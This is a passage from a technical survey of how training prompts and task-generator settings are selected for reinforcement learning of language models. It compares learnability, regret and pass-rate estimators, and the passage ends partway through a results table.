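Learnability gives the same value to a task that the model solves 20% of the time and one that it solves 80% of the time. Regret gives the harder task three times the score, because the model has more left to gain on it. Regret would favour the very hardest tasks if there were no risk that every rollout fails. More rollouts reduce that risk, so the pass rate at which regret is highest falls, reaching about 0.06 with 64 rollouts.

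Ornith (2026), the developer of a family of open models that write some of their own training tasks, sets a target pass rate directly. Its difficulty score is a bell curve centred on a pass rate of 0.2, which Ornith says favours challenging tasks that still produce enough successes to learn from. The curve doesn't drop to zero for a task that is never solved. If its width were 0.2, such a task would still score 0.61. Ornith therefore multiplies the difficulty score by a validity score, so that a broken task scores zero. The validity score is based on checks such as whether clearly wrong solutions fail and high-confidence ones pass.

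The best target pass rate also depends on the purpose of training. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt's pass rate p to arcsin √p, the quantity GRPO roughly optimises. On that scale, GRPO gets about the same signal from every prompt whose pass rate isn't close to 0 or 1, so they argue that choosing a target pass rate means choosing an objective. The best target is 0.5 if the aim is to succeed on a single attempt, and 1/(2k) if the aim is at least one success in k attempts, which is 0.0625 for eight attempts. Ornith's target of 0.2 would suit a model that gets two or three attempts.

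The answer still depends on how training changes the pass rate. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also considers the chance of at least one success in N attempts, but finds that raising it requires improving solutions with a probability near 1/N, twice the value Okonkwo and colleagues found. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, whereas Okonkwo and colleagues assume that training moves arcsin √p in equal steps. Neither assumption is obviously right for a real model.

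Timing probably matters as well, though none of these works tests it. LILO measures its questions again before each update, so it can pick those the model currently solves half the time. Rewarding a model for writing tasks shapes the tasks it will write later, when it will be better at solving them. Aiming for a solve rate below 0.5 leaves some room for that improvement.

Evidence on which target works best is thin. Okonkwo and colleagues' method starts with a target pass rate of 0.5 and moves towards harder prompts as long as the predicted share of mixed groups stays within three percentage points of the highest available. If the pass rates were known exactly, the target would settle at about 0.34 with eight rollouts and 0.20 with sixteen. With the same number of rollouts, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 37.0% on six mathematics tests, against 35.1% for a bell curve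 fixed at 0.5 and 34.8% for random choice. But this method and the bell curve also estimate pass rates differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

### A random grade and a wrong answer key

All of these measures depend on the verifier marking answers correctly. Suppose a faulty verifier ignores the answer and passes half of attempts at random. The pass rate is 0.5, so learnability is at its maximum and 99% of groups are mixed. Average regret with eight rollouts is 0.50, not far below its peak of 0.65. Ornith's curve gives the prompt a lower score, but only because the verifier passes half the attempts. If it passed a fifth of them, the prompt would match the curve's target exactly.

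Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, rate a verifier by the share of correct attempts it passes minus the share of incorrect attempts it passes. A perfect verifier scores 1 and a random one scores 0. In their model of GRPO, the average movement towards correct answers is proportional to this score, so training on a prompt with a random verifier produces no improvement on average. Each update still makes some attempts more likely and others less likely, so the weights drift at random.

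Learning progress is the only measure here that correctly rates a randomly graded prompt as uninformative, since the pass rate stays at 0.5 however long the model trains. But estimates of learning progress are noisy. With eight rollouts before training and eight after, the measured change on such a prompt has a typical error of 0.25. An algorithm that picks the largest measured gains from thousands of prompts would therefore choose many randomly graded ones.

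Foster and colleagues give a slightly different example, a question asking whether a coin someone has just flipped landed heads or tails. They note that the model may be unable to learn the answer even though the question has high learnability. If the answer key is fixed at heads, though, training will teach the model to answer heads, and the pass rate will climb to 1. Learning progress will also be high, although the model has only memorised one answer.

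When a prompt's answer key is wrong, its scores depend on whether the model ever gives the key's answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the error inactive if the model never does and active if it sometimes does. For example, if a word problem's true answer is 10 but its key has 12, and none of the eight rollouts gives 12, they all fail, and learnability, regret and learning progress are all 0. It is correct to score this prompt as uninformative, and it uses only the compute for its rollouts.

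However, those rollouts can matter. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics questions, replacing some of the answers with strings the model was unlikely to produce. Its average score on six tests was 44.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong, 38.7% when 30% were wrong and 36.1% when 50% were wrong. Before this training, it scored 24.8%. The pool was small, so only 400 usable questions remained when half the answers were wrong.

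If five of the eight rollouts answer 12, the pass rate is 0.625. Learnability is 0.23, close to its maximum, and regret is 0.375. Learning progress fails too, because the pass rate rises as the model learns to give the wrong answer. On Rad and colleagues' scale, this verifier scores below zero because it fails every correct attempt and passes some incorrect ones. In their model, training on such a prompt eventually makes wrong answers predominate.

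They are more optimistic about verifiers that err at random. They predict that as long as the verifier is better than chance, its errors slow learning down without changing where it ends. Their experiments, in which they artificially corrupted the rewards for a small model writing Python programs, agree with this. The errors from a wrong answer key are not random, though, because the key makes the same mistake every time.

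*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five newer training methods on data with wrong labels, and none did better than plain GRPO. On AIME problems, performance began to collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving. One of the five methods, DAPO, discards a prompt's rollouts if they all get the same reward. This removes mislabeled prompts when the model never gives the wrong label as its answer, but keeps the harmful ones, where it sometimes does.

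Changes in the model's most common answer to a question provide a clue that the pass rate alone doesn't. Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that, with half the answer keys wrong, correct answers became more common early in training even on the mislabelled questions, because practice on the correctly labelled ones carried over. They track the most common answer to each question and substitute it for the key when its share keeps rising and it stays the same from one round to the next. With half the keys wrong in the inactive sense, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%, about what the model scored with a tenth of them wrong. The method in effect measures learning progress on answers instead of on prompts. Their theory assumes, however, that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the one in the key, which isn't so in the word problem.

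## Choosing from an existing pool

To pick informative prompts from a pool, an algorithm needs the model's current pass rate on each one, and every update changes those rates. It can measure them by having the model attempt more prompts than the update needs, which takes a lot of compute, or predict them from earlier results, which takes very little compute but may give badly wrong estimates.

### Trying more questions than needed

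LILO measures the learnability of questions by having the model try them before each update. In one setup that Foster and colleagues used, each update needs 64 questions with eight attempts at each. LILO draws 256 questions at random from the pool, has the model try each one eight times, and keeps the 64 with the highest learnability. The training software updates the model on the existing attempts at those 64 questions and discards the other 1,536 attempts. For the next update, LILO draws another 256 questions without using earlier results.

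The extra attempts slow training proportionally less when generating attempts already takes up most of the training time. With Rho-Math-1B, a model with a billion weights, an ordinary PPO training step took 220 seconds, with 20 spent generating attempts and 200 updating the weights. LILO quadrupled the generation time, which lengthened the step to 280 seconds. VinePPO, a variant of PPO that evaluates each step of a solution by generating many continuations from it, already spent 1,500 of the 2,000 seconds in a training step on generation, and LILO added only 50.

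In *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with dynamic sampling, a rule from DAPO that keeps drawing until it has a full batch of questions the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. This used nearly eight times as many rollouts as choosing questions at random, and the run took 47.9 hours instead of 17.2.

Foster and colleagues compared LILO with random choice in five combinations of training method and pool, and LILO finished ahead in all of them. They first used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-1.5B on ORZ57K, a collection of 57,000 mathematics questions. LILO reached the best score of the random run in 1.5 times fewer steps, and its final score, averaged over five tests, was 37.1%, compared with 35.5% for random choice. In the other four combinations, they trained Rho-Math-1B on MATH and GSM8K. On MATH, LILO raised the final accuracy from 19.1%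 to 21.8% with PPO and from 22.8% to 24.9% with VinePPO. On GSM8K, it raised the final accuracy from 51.1% to 53.2% with PPO and from 53.2% to 55.9% with VinePPO. In these four combinations, LILO matched the best score of random choice in 1.9 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

The savings are smaller when measured in hours rather than steps. PPO on MATH needed 2.5 times fewer steps, but each took 27% longer, so the run was about twice as fast. The GRPO run needed only 1.5 times fewer steps. If generating a normal batch took as long as updating on it, LILO would make each step 2.5 times as long, and the GRPO run would take longer overall.

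One way to save compute is to find learnable questions once and reuse them for several training steps. Foster and colleagues tried this, drawing half of each batch from a store of learnable questions and half at random. When they refreshed the store every 5, 10 or 50 steps, the model overfitted, improving on the stored questions but not on new ones. The overfitting stopped only when they refreshed the store at every step.

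They also tried a version that gives every candidate question two attempts, then allocates further attempts in pairs, with probability proportional to each question's estimated learnability so far. It used no more attempts than random choice, and its batches were almost as learnable as LILO's usual ones. But two attempts give only a rough estimate of learnability. If both succeed or both fail, the estimate is 0 and the question gets no more attempts. This happens five times in eight for a question that the model solves a quarter of the time.

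### A running estimate for each prompt

*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoPPS (Model Predictive Prompt Selection). This method estimates the model's pass rate on a prompt from its recorded results each time it trained on that prompt, so no extra attempts are needed.

The record consists of two numbers, α and β, which are roughly the counts of past successes and failures. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each pass rate between 0 and 1 is. The curve's average is α / (α + β), and it gets narrower as the counts grow. Every prompt starts with α = 1 and β = 1, which makes all pass rates equally plausible. After n new attempts with s successes, the update is

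new α = λ × old α + (1 − λ) × 1 + s

new β = λ × old β + (1 − λ) × 1 + (n − s)

The constant λ sets how much weight MoPPS gives to earlier attempts. At λ = 1, they keep their full weight. At λ = 0.5, the value Qu and colleagues used for Countdown, each new group of attempts halves the weight of all earlier ones.

The model solved the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 three times in eight. The new α is 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4 and the new β is 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 6, so the estimated pass rate is 0.40. If the model attempts the puzzle again after more training and solves it six times in eight, α becomes 2 + 0.5 + 6 = 8.5, β becomes 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5, and the estimate rises to 0.61. With λ at 1, it would rise only to 0.56. Both estimates are below the latest pass rate of 0.75, though that figure is also noisy.

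To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random value from each candidate's curve and takes the prompts whose values fall closest to 0.5. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, allows prompts with few recorded attempts to be chosen. After its first visit, the puzzle above has a 38% chance of drawing a value between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% for a puzzle the model has never tried and about 1% for one it failed on all eight attempts (α = 1, β = 9).

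That last figure shows a weakness in MoPPS, which updates a prompt's record only when the model trains on that prompt. If the model later becomes able to solve the puzzle half the time, MoPPS will still rate it as almost unsolvable and will rarely choose it, so the rating is unlikely to be corrected.

Qu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on the 7,500 training questions of MATH and tested it on five mathematics tests. Its average score was 48.6% with random choice, 51.8% with MoPPS and 52.0% with dynamic sampling. Random choice and MoPPS each used 737,000 rollouts, while dynamic sampling used 2.9 million. After training on 2,000 Countdown puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B solved 74.5% of new puzzles with MoPPS and 69.9% with random choice. On a harder set, it solved 47.0% with MoPPS and 39.4% with random choice. MoPPS also works with PPO when the model makes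 a single attempt per prompt, whereas dynamic sampling needs a group of results to inspect.

In ablations on Countdown, keeping the whole record (λ = 1) and keeping only the latest result (λ = 0) both did worse than λ = 0.5. Aiming for a pass rate of 0.3 or 0.7 did worse than 0.5, and the 0.3 target filled too much of the batch with prompts the model never solved. On MATH, estimating every pass rate before training and never updating it worked at first, but fell behind as the estimates went out of date.

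### When the record goes out of date

Zhu and colleagues found that MoPPS's predicted success rate was off by about 0.40 on average when they trained Qwen3-0.6B on MATH. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found smaller errors for MoPPS's estimator and four others, but they still exceeded 0.25 and began to grow after about 40 training steps. Some error is unavoidable, since the success rates in two separate groups of eight attempts by the same model differ by about 0.17.

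Zhu and colleagues' remedy, KGPS (Kalman-Guided Prompt Selection), borrows the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy readings. Here the moving object is the pass rate. KGPS tracks it as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a pass rate of 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. For every prompt it stores an estimate and a variance, P, that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Whenever the model's weights change, P grows for every prompt in the pool, including those the model didn't train on, and it grows more if the weights moved further. When new results arrive, the estimate moves towards them by the fraction

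K = P / (P + R), where R = 1 / (n p(1 − p))

R is the noise in the new result, so KGPS trusts a new result more when the old estimate is uncertain.

For the Countdown puzzle with an old estimate of 0.375, the log-odds are −0.51 and R is about 0.53. The new result, six out of eight, has log-odds of 1.10. If P is also 0.53, K is 0.5, and the estimate moves halfway to the new result in log-odds, which gives a pass rate of 0.57. If the model has changed a lot since the last visit and P has reached 1.6, K is 0.75 and the estimate moves to 0.67. MoPPS would give the same estimate in both cases.

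KGPS then ranks prompts by their average learnability over the pass rates that are plausible given the estimate and its variance. When a prompt goes unused, its variance grows, more middling pass rates become plausible, and KGPS eventually tries it again. Qwen3-4B trained on MATH averaged 47.9% across six tests with random choice, 50.1% with MoPPS, 50.8% with dynamic sampling and 51.7% with KGPS. KGPS took slightly less time than random choice. When Zhu and colleagues made the variance grow by a fixed amount instead of tying its growth to the change in the weights, the 0.6-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH fell by 1.2 points.

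Zhou and colleagues' method, DARE, corrects the old results. It stores recent attempts at each prompt, along with how probable each one was for the model that wrote it. Before reusing an attempt, it weights it by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the store holds one success and one failure, so that a plain average gives 0.5. If the current model is twice as likely as the old model to write the successful attempt and half as likely to write the failed one, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and the estimate becomes 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. The ratio can become very large for a long attempt, so DARE caps it at about 55. This estimator had the lowest error of those Zhou and colleagues tested, close to the unavoidable error of 0.17.

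DARE favours prompts with an estimated pass rate near 0.5. Zhou and colleagues say it also keeps easy and hard prompts in training so that the model doesn't forget old skills. This is doubtful, because under their formula and settings a prompt at 0.5 is about 6,000 times as likely to be drawn as one at 0.3 or 0.7.

### Prompts without a record

Per-prompt records work only if the model returns to the same prompts. In Qu and colleagues' MATH experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, 287,000 rollouts gave each question fewer than five visits on average. Because each visit uses several rollouts, the same number would not cover a pool of 40,000 questions even once.

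Self-Evolving Curriculum (Xiaoyin Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps records for whole categories of problems, such as a difficulty level or problem type. According to *BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it treats the choice of category as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs and has to divide the plays between the best machine so far and others that might turn out better. Here each category is a machine, and its payoff is the average size of the advantage, meaning how far the rewards lie from the group's average. The payoffs change as the model learns, so recent results have to count for more.

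If answers are either right or wrong and GRPO's division is left out, the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability. Suppose the categories are Countdown puzzles with three, four and five numbers, and the model solves 90%, 50% and 5% of attempts, with little variation within each category. The average sizes are then 0.18, 0.50 and about 0.10, so the bandit would mostly choose puzzles with four numbers. Every batch adds to a category's record, so the estimates settle quickly even in a huge pool. But people have to define the categories, and the method doesn't distinguish promising questions from hopeless ones in the same category.

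Shen and colleagues' own method, BOTS, keeps a record for each question and fills the gaps with predictions based on the scores of two other models, one weak and one strong. It uses average scores on the latest batch to place the model in training between the two. For example, if the weak model averages 0.3, the strong one 0.7 and the model in training 0.4, the model in training is a quarter of the way from the weak model to the strong one. If it has never tried a question that the weak model solves 20% of the time and the strong one 80%, its predicted pass rate on that question is 0.35. BOTS gives this prediction a tenth of the weight of a real group of attempts. It also shrinks every record by a tenth at each step, whether or not the model trained on that question, so the effect of early failures soon fades.

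Shen and colleagues varied the weight of the borrowed scores while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. Without borrowed scores, the early batches were hardly better than random ones, because the records were nearly empty. With borrowed scores alone, the method started quickly but later picked more and more questions that the model always solved. A weight between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best overall. The training collection came with scores from the two reference models, but for other collections someone would have to run both models on every question once.

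*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* describes GPS (Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection), a method that uses a small predictor and needs no reference models. From a numerical representation of each prompt's text and the results of recent batches, the predictor learns to estimate the pass rate on any prompt, including ones the model has never seen. GPS also favors batches whose prompts differ from each other and from those in the previous batch. Removing this preference for variety substantially reduced performance in a Countdown experiment, so better estimates of difficulty do not account for all of the method's gain.

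Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, found an estimate of the pass rate in a quantity that some training methods already compute. They use a kind of training, based on so-called GFlowNets, that tries to keep the model from settling on just a few ways of answering. It gives each possible answer a target probability, which is higher if the answer is correct. This requires an extra learned number for each prompt, the partition function Z, whose original purpose was only to make the target probabilities add up to 1. For each attempt, training tries to make two quantities equal:

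log Z + log(new probability) and log(old probability) + reward / β

where β is a constant. One update barely changes the model, so the two probabilities nearly cancel, and the best single value of log Z for all attempts is the average reward divided by β. Multiplying log Z by β therefore gives the pass rate. If β were 0.5 and the pass rate 0.375, log Z would be 0.75. Kim and colleagues measured the part of the formula that this shortcut ignores and found that it stayed below 0.004.

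PACED-RL trains on the prompts with estimates nearest 0.5 and also replays correct answers to prompts whose estimates were furthest off. It raised scores on AIME problems by up to 29.1% over GRPO and by up to 40.0% over FlowRL, an earlier GFlowNet method. GRPO has a different training objective, and FlowRL doesn't replay answers in this way, so neither comparison isolates the effect of choosing prompts.

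### How much better than random choice

Almost every method here beats random choice in its designers' own experiments. MoPPS is the most useful method for checking whether that advantage holds in other experiments, because several other groups have compared their own methods with it.

| Comparison made for | Model | Training pool | Random choice (%) | MoPPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 48.6 | 51.8 |
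| MoPPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| GPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR, 40,300 questions | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| GPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepScaleR, 40,300 questions | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| KGPS | Qwen3-0.6B | MATH | 29.1 | 30.0 |
| KGPS | Qwen3-4B | MATH | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| KGPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| DARE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mixed, 35,512 questions | 67.4 | 69.7 |

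The scores are averages over five or six mathematics tests, except in the DARE row, which uses a single test of 500 MATH questions. MoPPS beat random choice in every comparison, by 0.4 to 4.1 points. It gained least on the largest pool, as expected of a method that relies on revisiting tasks. That test is unlikely to have been unfair to MoPPS, since several of its designers also designed the rival method, GPS. On the same pool, GPS gained 1.6 points over random choice with the smaller model and 1.9 with the larger. GPS took no longer than random choice with the smaller model, but 49 hours instead of 40 with the larger.

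Much of the largest gain in the table, that of KGPS, must come from its random baseline going wrong. Zhu and colleagues, who tested KGPS, and Qu and colleagues both trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH with a similar number of rollouts. On the five tests they share, random choice averaged 59.3% for Qu and colleagues but only 48.4% for Zhu and colleagues. Qu and colleagues scored the same model at 55.0% before training, so Zhu and colleagues' random run seems to have made the model worse. KGPS averaged 59.5% on those tests, 11 points above its own random baseline but about the same as Qu and colleagues' random baseline. The two groups may have used different settings, such as the maximum answer length, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

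Qu and colleagues report a milder version of this. They say that performance collapsed with random choice on MATH, probably because the model's answers had become too uniform for it to discover better ones. Preventing a collapse is a benefit of choosing prompts well, but it is different from teaching the model more, and a more cautious training setup might prevent a collapse even with random prompts.

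Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that choosing prompts by difficulty mainly speeds up training. Before building DARE, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO using six ways of estimating difficulty, each with the same rule of choosing prompts near a pass rate of 0.5. Most reached a given score in fewer steps and hours than random choice. Their final scores on the 500 MATH questions were between 67.9% and 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random choice. With 500 questions, chance alone can move a score by about two points.

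More accurate estimates of question difficulty didn't raise the final score. Zhou and colleagues' corrected estimator finished at 69.8%, the same as a method in which the model itself judges how hard each question is, even though that method often mistook easy questions for hard ones. Better estimates mainly sped up early progress.

Shen and colleagues compared BOTS with random choice on two measures, the number of steps needed to match the random run's best score and the best score reached, and the results varied by subject. On mathematics, BOTS needed 72% of the steps with a 1.5-billion-weight model and 63% with a 7-billion-weight model, and its best scores were 5% and 4% higher in relative terms. On logic problems, its best scores were level with random choice for both models, though the larger model needed half the steps and the smaller one slightly more. On programming, BOTS improved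 the smaller model's best score by 3%, but it didn't improve the larger model's and took slightly longer.

Shen and colleagues' version of MoPPS did worse than random choice on logic with the smaller model, but this is not a fair test because they ran it without forgetting. Qu and colleagues used that setting for MATH but had found it harmful on Countdown.

Foster and colleagues note that Alex Havrilla and colleagues tried a curriculum method from game-playing agents on a language model in 2024 and saw no improvement over PPO. Foster and colleagues also applied LILO to Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, using the same questions as before. LILO still found plenty of questions with mixed results, but training on them hardly improved the model. The researchers suggest that the model may have reached its capacity, or may have been forgetting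 old questions as it learned new ones.

The paper's main argument that LILO does more than speed up training is that it often levelled off at a higher score than random choice, which would therefore not have caught up even with more training. This fits the MATH runs, where the gap kept widening, but with PPO on GSM8K, random choice was catching up towards the end. In all the runs, the relation between training and test accuracy was roughly the same with and without LILO, so the model learned to solve more of the training questions but was no better at carrying the gains over to new ones.

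Larger gains have come from changing how the model trains on each prompt as well as choosing the prompts. The full DARE method gives the model only four attempts at an easy prompt and rewards shorter correct answers. It gives 16 attempts at a hard prompt, some with an earlier successful solution as a hint. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it reached 72.6% on the 500 MATH questions, compared with 69.8% for choosing prompts alone. In an ablation on the 7-billion-weight version, the reported gain from choosing prompts was about eight points on average over four tests. But three of the four baseline scores match those given elsewhere for the 1.5-billion-weight model, so the ablation may compare a large model with a small one.

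The pool also limits every method. When Foster and colleagues trained on GSM8K, the model eventually solved nearly 95% of the training questions, and LILO could no longer fill its batches with learnable ones. They got better batches by trying eight times as many questions as each update needed, rather than four times, so finding useful questions takes more computation as the model improves.

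## Adjusting the settings of a task generator

A fixed pool of tasks runs short of learnable ones as the model improves, but a procedural generator can keep making new ones. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with verifiers, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. With a generator, choosing the training tasks means choosing the generator's settings.

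### Why the hard settings aren't obvious

Changing one setting of a Countdown generator can make its puzzles harder in one way and easier in another. Adding a fifth number increases the paths to search from 1,152 to 46,080, but more of those paths reach the target, so a five-number puzzle often has several solutions where a four-number puzzle has one. The settings also interact. A target near 1,000 is reasonable with six numbers up to 100, but almost always impossible with three numbers up to 10, because the most they can make is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

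Stojanovski and colleagues chose an easy and a hard preset for each generator, and some of their choices show guesswork. Easy Countdown has four to six numbers and hard Countdown has three to nine, so some hard puzzles are shorter than any easy one. In a small Sudoku with 16 cells, the easy preset leaves 8 to 12 cells blank and the hard preset only 6 to 10. The presets are right on the whole, since most of the models they tested did worse on the hard ones. But an average over many tasks is little help in finding the settings that a particular model can almost manage.

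### Climbing a ladder

The simplest way to automate the settings is to have people rank them by difficulty and move the model to harder ones based on its results. Stojanovski and colleagues tried this on spelling words backwards. They started Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three-letter words, and the software lengthened the words whenever the model's performance over 20 steps passed 70%. The model learned faster than a copy trained on words of every length from the start, and it finished with a higher score on a test of all lengths.

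In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to 400 generators that they wrote by hand, for tasks such as sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each generator has one difficulty level, which starts at 0. They designed the levels so that a solver who can do every task at one level can also do every task at the level below. For example, a solver who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten by adding a number smaller than the rest to the front of the list. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, the software adds a harder one. It draws tasks evenly from the top four levels, so the model still gets many tasks that it often fails.

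To test the ladder, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With levels fixed at 0 and 1, the model mastered every task and the training signal vanished. With levels spread from 0 to 100, most tasks were too hard to teach it anything. The ladder did about as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20 or better, even though that range matched the test exactly, which nobody could arrange in practice. They then trained four models on 256 generators at once. After 400 steps, the generators' top levels ranged from 0 to 12, so the same level was evidently harder in some generators than in others. For all four models, the ladder did better than training on levels 0 to 20 in every generator.

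Writing 400 generators by hand is a lot of work, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, automated most of it. They started from programming-contest problems, which come with correct solutions. A language model, GLM-4.6, wrote a program for each problem that produces random inputs. The model being trained then has to work out the output by reasoning, without running code. Xu and colleagues kept a generator only if several independent solutions gave the same outputs for its inputs, which catches malformed inputs, and if the outputs varied enough that the model couldn't succeed by repeating a common answer. This produced 2,739 generators.

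SCALER moves the difficulty in both directions. After each step,

new level = old level + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

where β sets the speed of adjustment. If β were 1 and the target 0.5, six successes in eight attempts would raise the level by a quarter. The software rounds fractional levels by mixing tasks from the two nearest whole ones. If the model gets worse at a task, the level falls again, whereas RLVE's ladder only goes up.

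SCALER also changes which generators are in use. The model trains on 64 at a time. The software retires a generator if its level has stopped rising over the last ten steps, if the model has failed every attempt for five steps, or if the level has been at its maximum for five steps. A randomly chosen generator replaces it, and the retired one may return later. In ablations with Qwen3-4B-Base, choosing either levels or generators at random lowered the results. On five outside tests, SCALER averaged 54.3%, against 53.5% for training on RLVE's generators. With a smaller model, the scores were 40.2% and 37.8%. These gaps are modest, but SCALER's generators took far less human work.

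### Searching without a ladder

Countdown and Sokoban tasks don't fit neatly into a single order of difficulty. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, a small grid with many boxes can be harder than a large grid with few. Faro and colleagues designed Frontier Learning for generators with several settings and no known order of difficulty. They call each combination of settings a level, and the method uses the model's own results to search among levels.

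The software begins with a buffer of eight levels spread across the range of each setting. At every training step it draws four levels from the buffer, generates 16 puzzles from each, and has the model attempt each puzzle eight times. It uses the same 512 attempts to train the model and to score the levels.

A level's score is its average regret over the last 16 puzzles. If the model solves eight of the puzzles in three out of eight attempts each, four in every attempt and four in none, the first eight each have a regret of 5/8 and the rest have 0. The level's score is then 0.31.

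The software ranks the levels by regret plus 0.05 for each step since it last used them, and it favours the top of the ranking when it draws. The second term makes it retest levels it hasn't used recently, since an impossible level may have become possible. With eight attempts per puzzle, the highest possible regret is 0.875, so 18 steps without use add more to a level's score than any regret can. The method does not seem to depend on this weight. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the Countdown score was 39.2% at the usual weight, 40.7% at 0.02 and 38.8% at 0.

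New levels enter the buffer through random generation or mutation. The software replaces each drawn level with a random one 30% of the time. Otherwise, it may mutate the drawn level by changing one setting slightly, for instance from four numbers to five. The chance of mutation is 40% if the model's pass rate on the level is between 5% and 95%, 25% if the level is easier than that, and 2% if it is harder. The direction of the change is random, so many mutants are easier than the original level. Once the buffer holds 100 levels, each new level replaces the one with the lowest priority, so levels the model no longer learns from tend to disappear.

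### How well the search works

Faro and colleagues tested the method on five tasks from Reasoning Gym, training a separate model on each task and averaging over four runs. The test puzzles came from levels not used in training.

| Task | Model | Training steps | Best baseline (%) | Frontier Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 200 | 33.8 | 39.2 |
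| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 200 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Largest island | Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 500 | 52.0 | 73.7 |
| Dice | Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 33.3 | 71.8 |

The gains after 200 steps are fairly small, and for decimal arithmetic the gain is about as large as the variation between runs. They come mainly from easy and medium puzzles, and on the hardest levels every method scored about the same.

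The longer runs gave very different results. In the dice task, the model has to calculate the exact probability of a result from rolling several dice with different numbers of sides. The baselines improved for 100 to 200 steps and then levelled off, while Frontier Learning kept improving. It ended with nearly perfect scores on two and three dice, 72.6% on four and 20.7% on five. None of the ordinary baselines passed 5.5% on four or five dice. The run took 28 hours, against 19 for the fastest baseline, but it had already reached 68.0% after 19 hours. This is the clearest case so far of automated choice doing more than speeding up training, because the baselines had stopped improving at much lower scores, though the model was only learning to calculate dice probabilities.

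Three of the baselines were at a disadvantage because they drew on a fixed set of levels, apparently the same eight that Frontier Learning starts from, though each level could still produce endless new puzzles. One of them, Self-Evolving Curriculum, was the strongest baseline at 33.3%. All three might have done better with many more starting levels. But more levels were not enough on their own. A baseline that drew fresh levels at every step scored 23.4%, and Frontier Learning without mutation, which also keeps adding levels, scored 33.5%.

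The other ablations on the dice task show what the parts contribute.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8 |
| No random levels | 62.5 |
| No random levels, no regret ranking, same mutation chance for every level | 47.1 |
| No regret ranking, same mutation chance for every level | 36.9 |
| No mutation | 33.5 |

Mutation matters most. Faro and colleagues explain that the great majority of levels are too easy or too hard, so a random one seldom helps, whereas a small change to a level that the model half solves usually produces a useful one. Random levels add nine points when levels are ranked by regret, but without the ranking they seem to do harm (36.9% against 47.1%), probably because nothing steers training away from the useless ones. The 47.1% result varied a lot between runs, so the harm is less certain. The ablations remove both ranking by regret and the more frequent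 mutation of informative levels, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

Faro and colleagues' baselines lack a more important comparison, with a ladder of levels like RLVE's. Four dice are clearly harder than three, so such a ladder could have climbed from two dice to five without any search. Their results show that a training method should keep moving to harder levels, but not that it has to search for them. Search should help most on tasks such as Sokoban, where people can't say which levels come next, and the measured gain there after 200 steps was four points.

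### The model rewrites its own settings

The rules so far use only the model's success rate. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model also reads how it failed and then chooses the settings itself. The task is a grid with holes in it, on which several agents have to reach their goals without colliding or falling in. The generator has 24 settings, three for each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10: the size's share of the training tasks, the proportion of cells that are holes, and the proportion of tasks in which an agent has to wait for another to pass.

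Training runs for three rounds of 4,000 tasks each, and the first round uses random settings. After each round, Qwen3-4B takes a fixed test, and software counts its failures by grid size and by type, such as collisions, falls and unreadable answers. The model reads these counts along with some general advice, the earlier settings and their results, and a note on training progress. It then writes the settings for the next round.

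All the training tasks have two agents, and the final test has three, four or five. The table gives the share of answers that were valid, meaning that every agent got to its goal safely.

| Training settings | 3 agents (%) | 4 agents (%) | 5 agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| One random configuration | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
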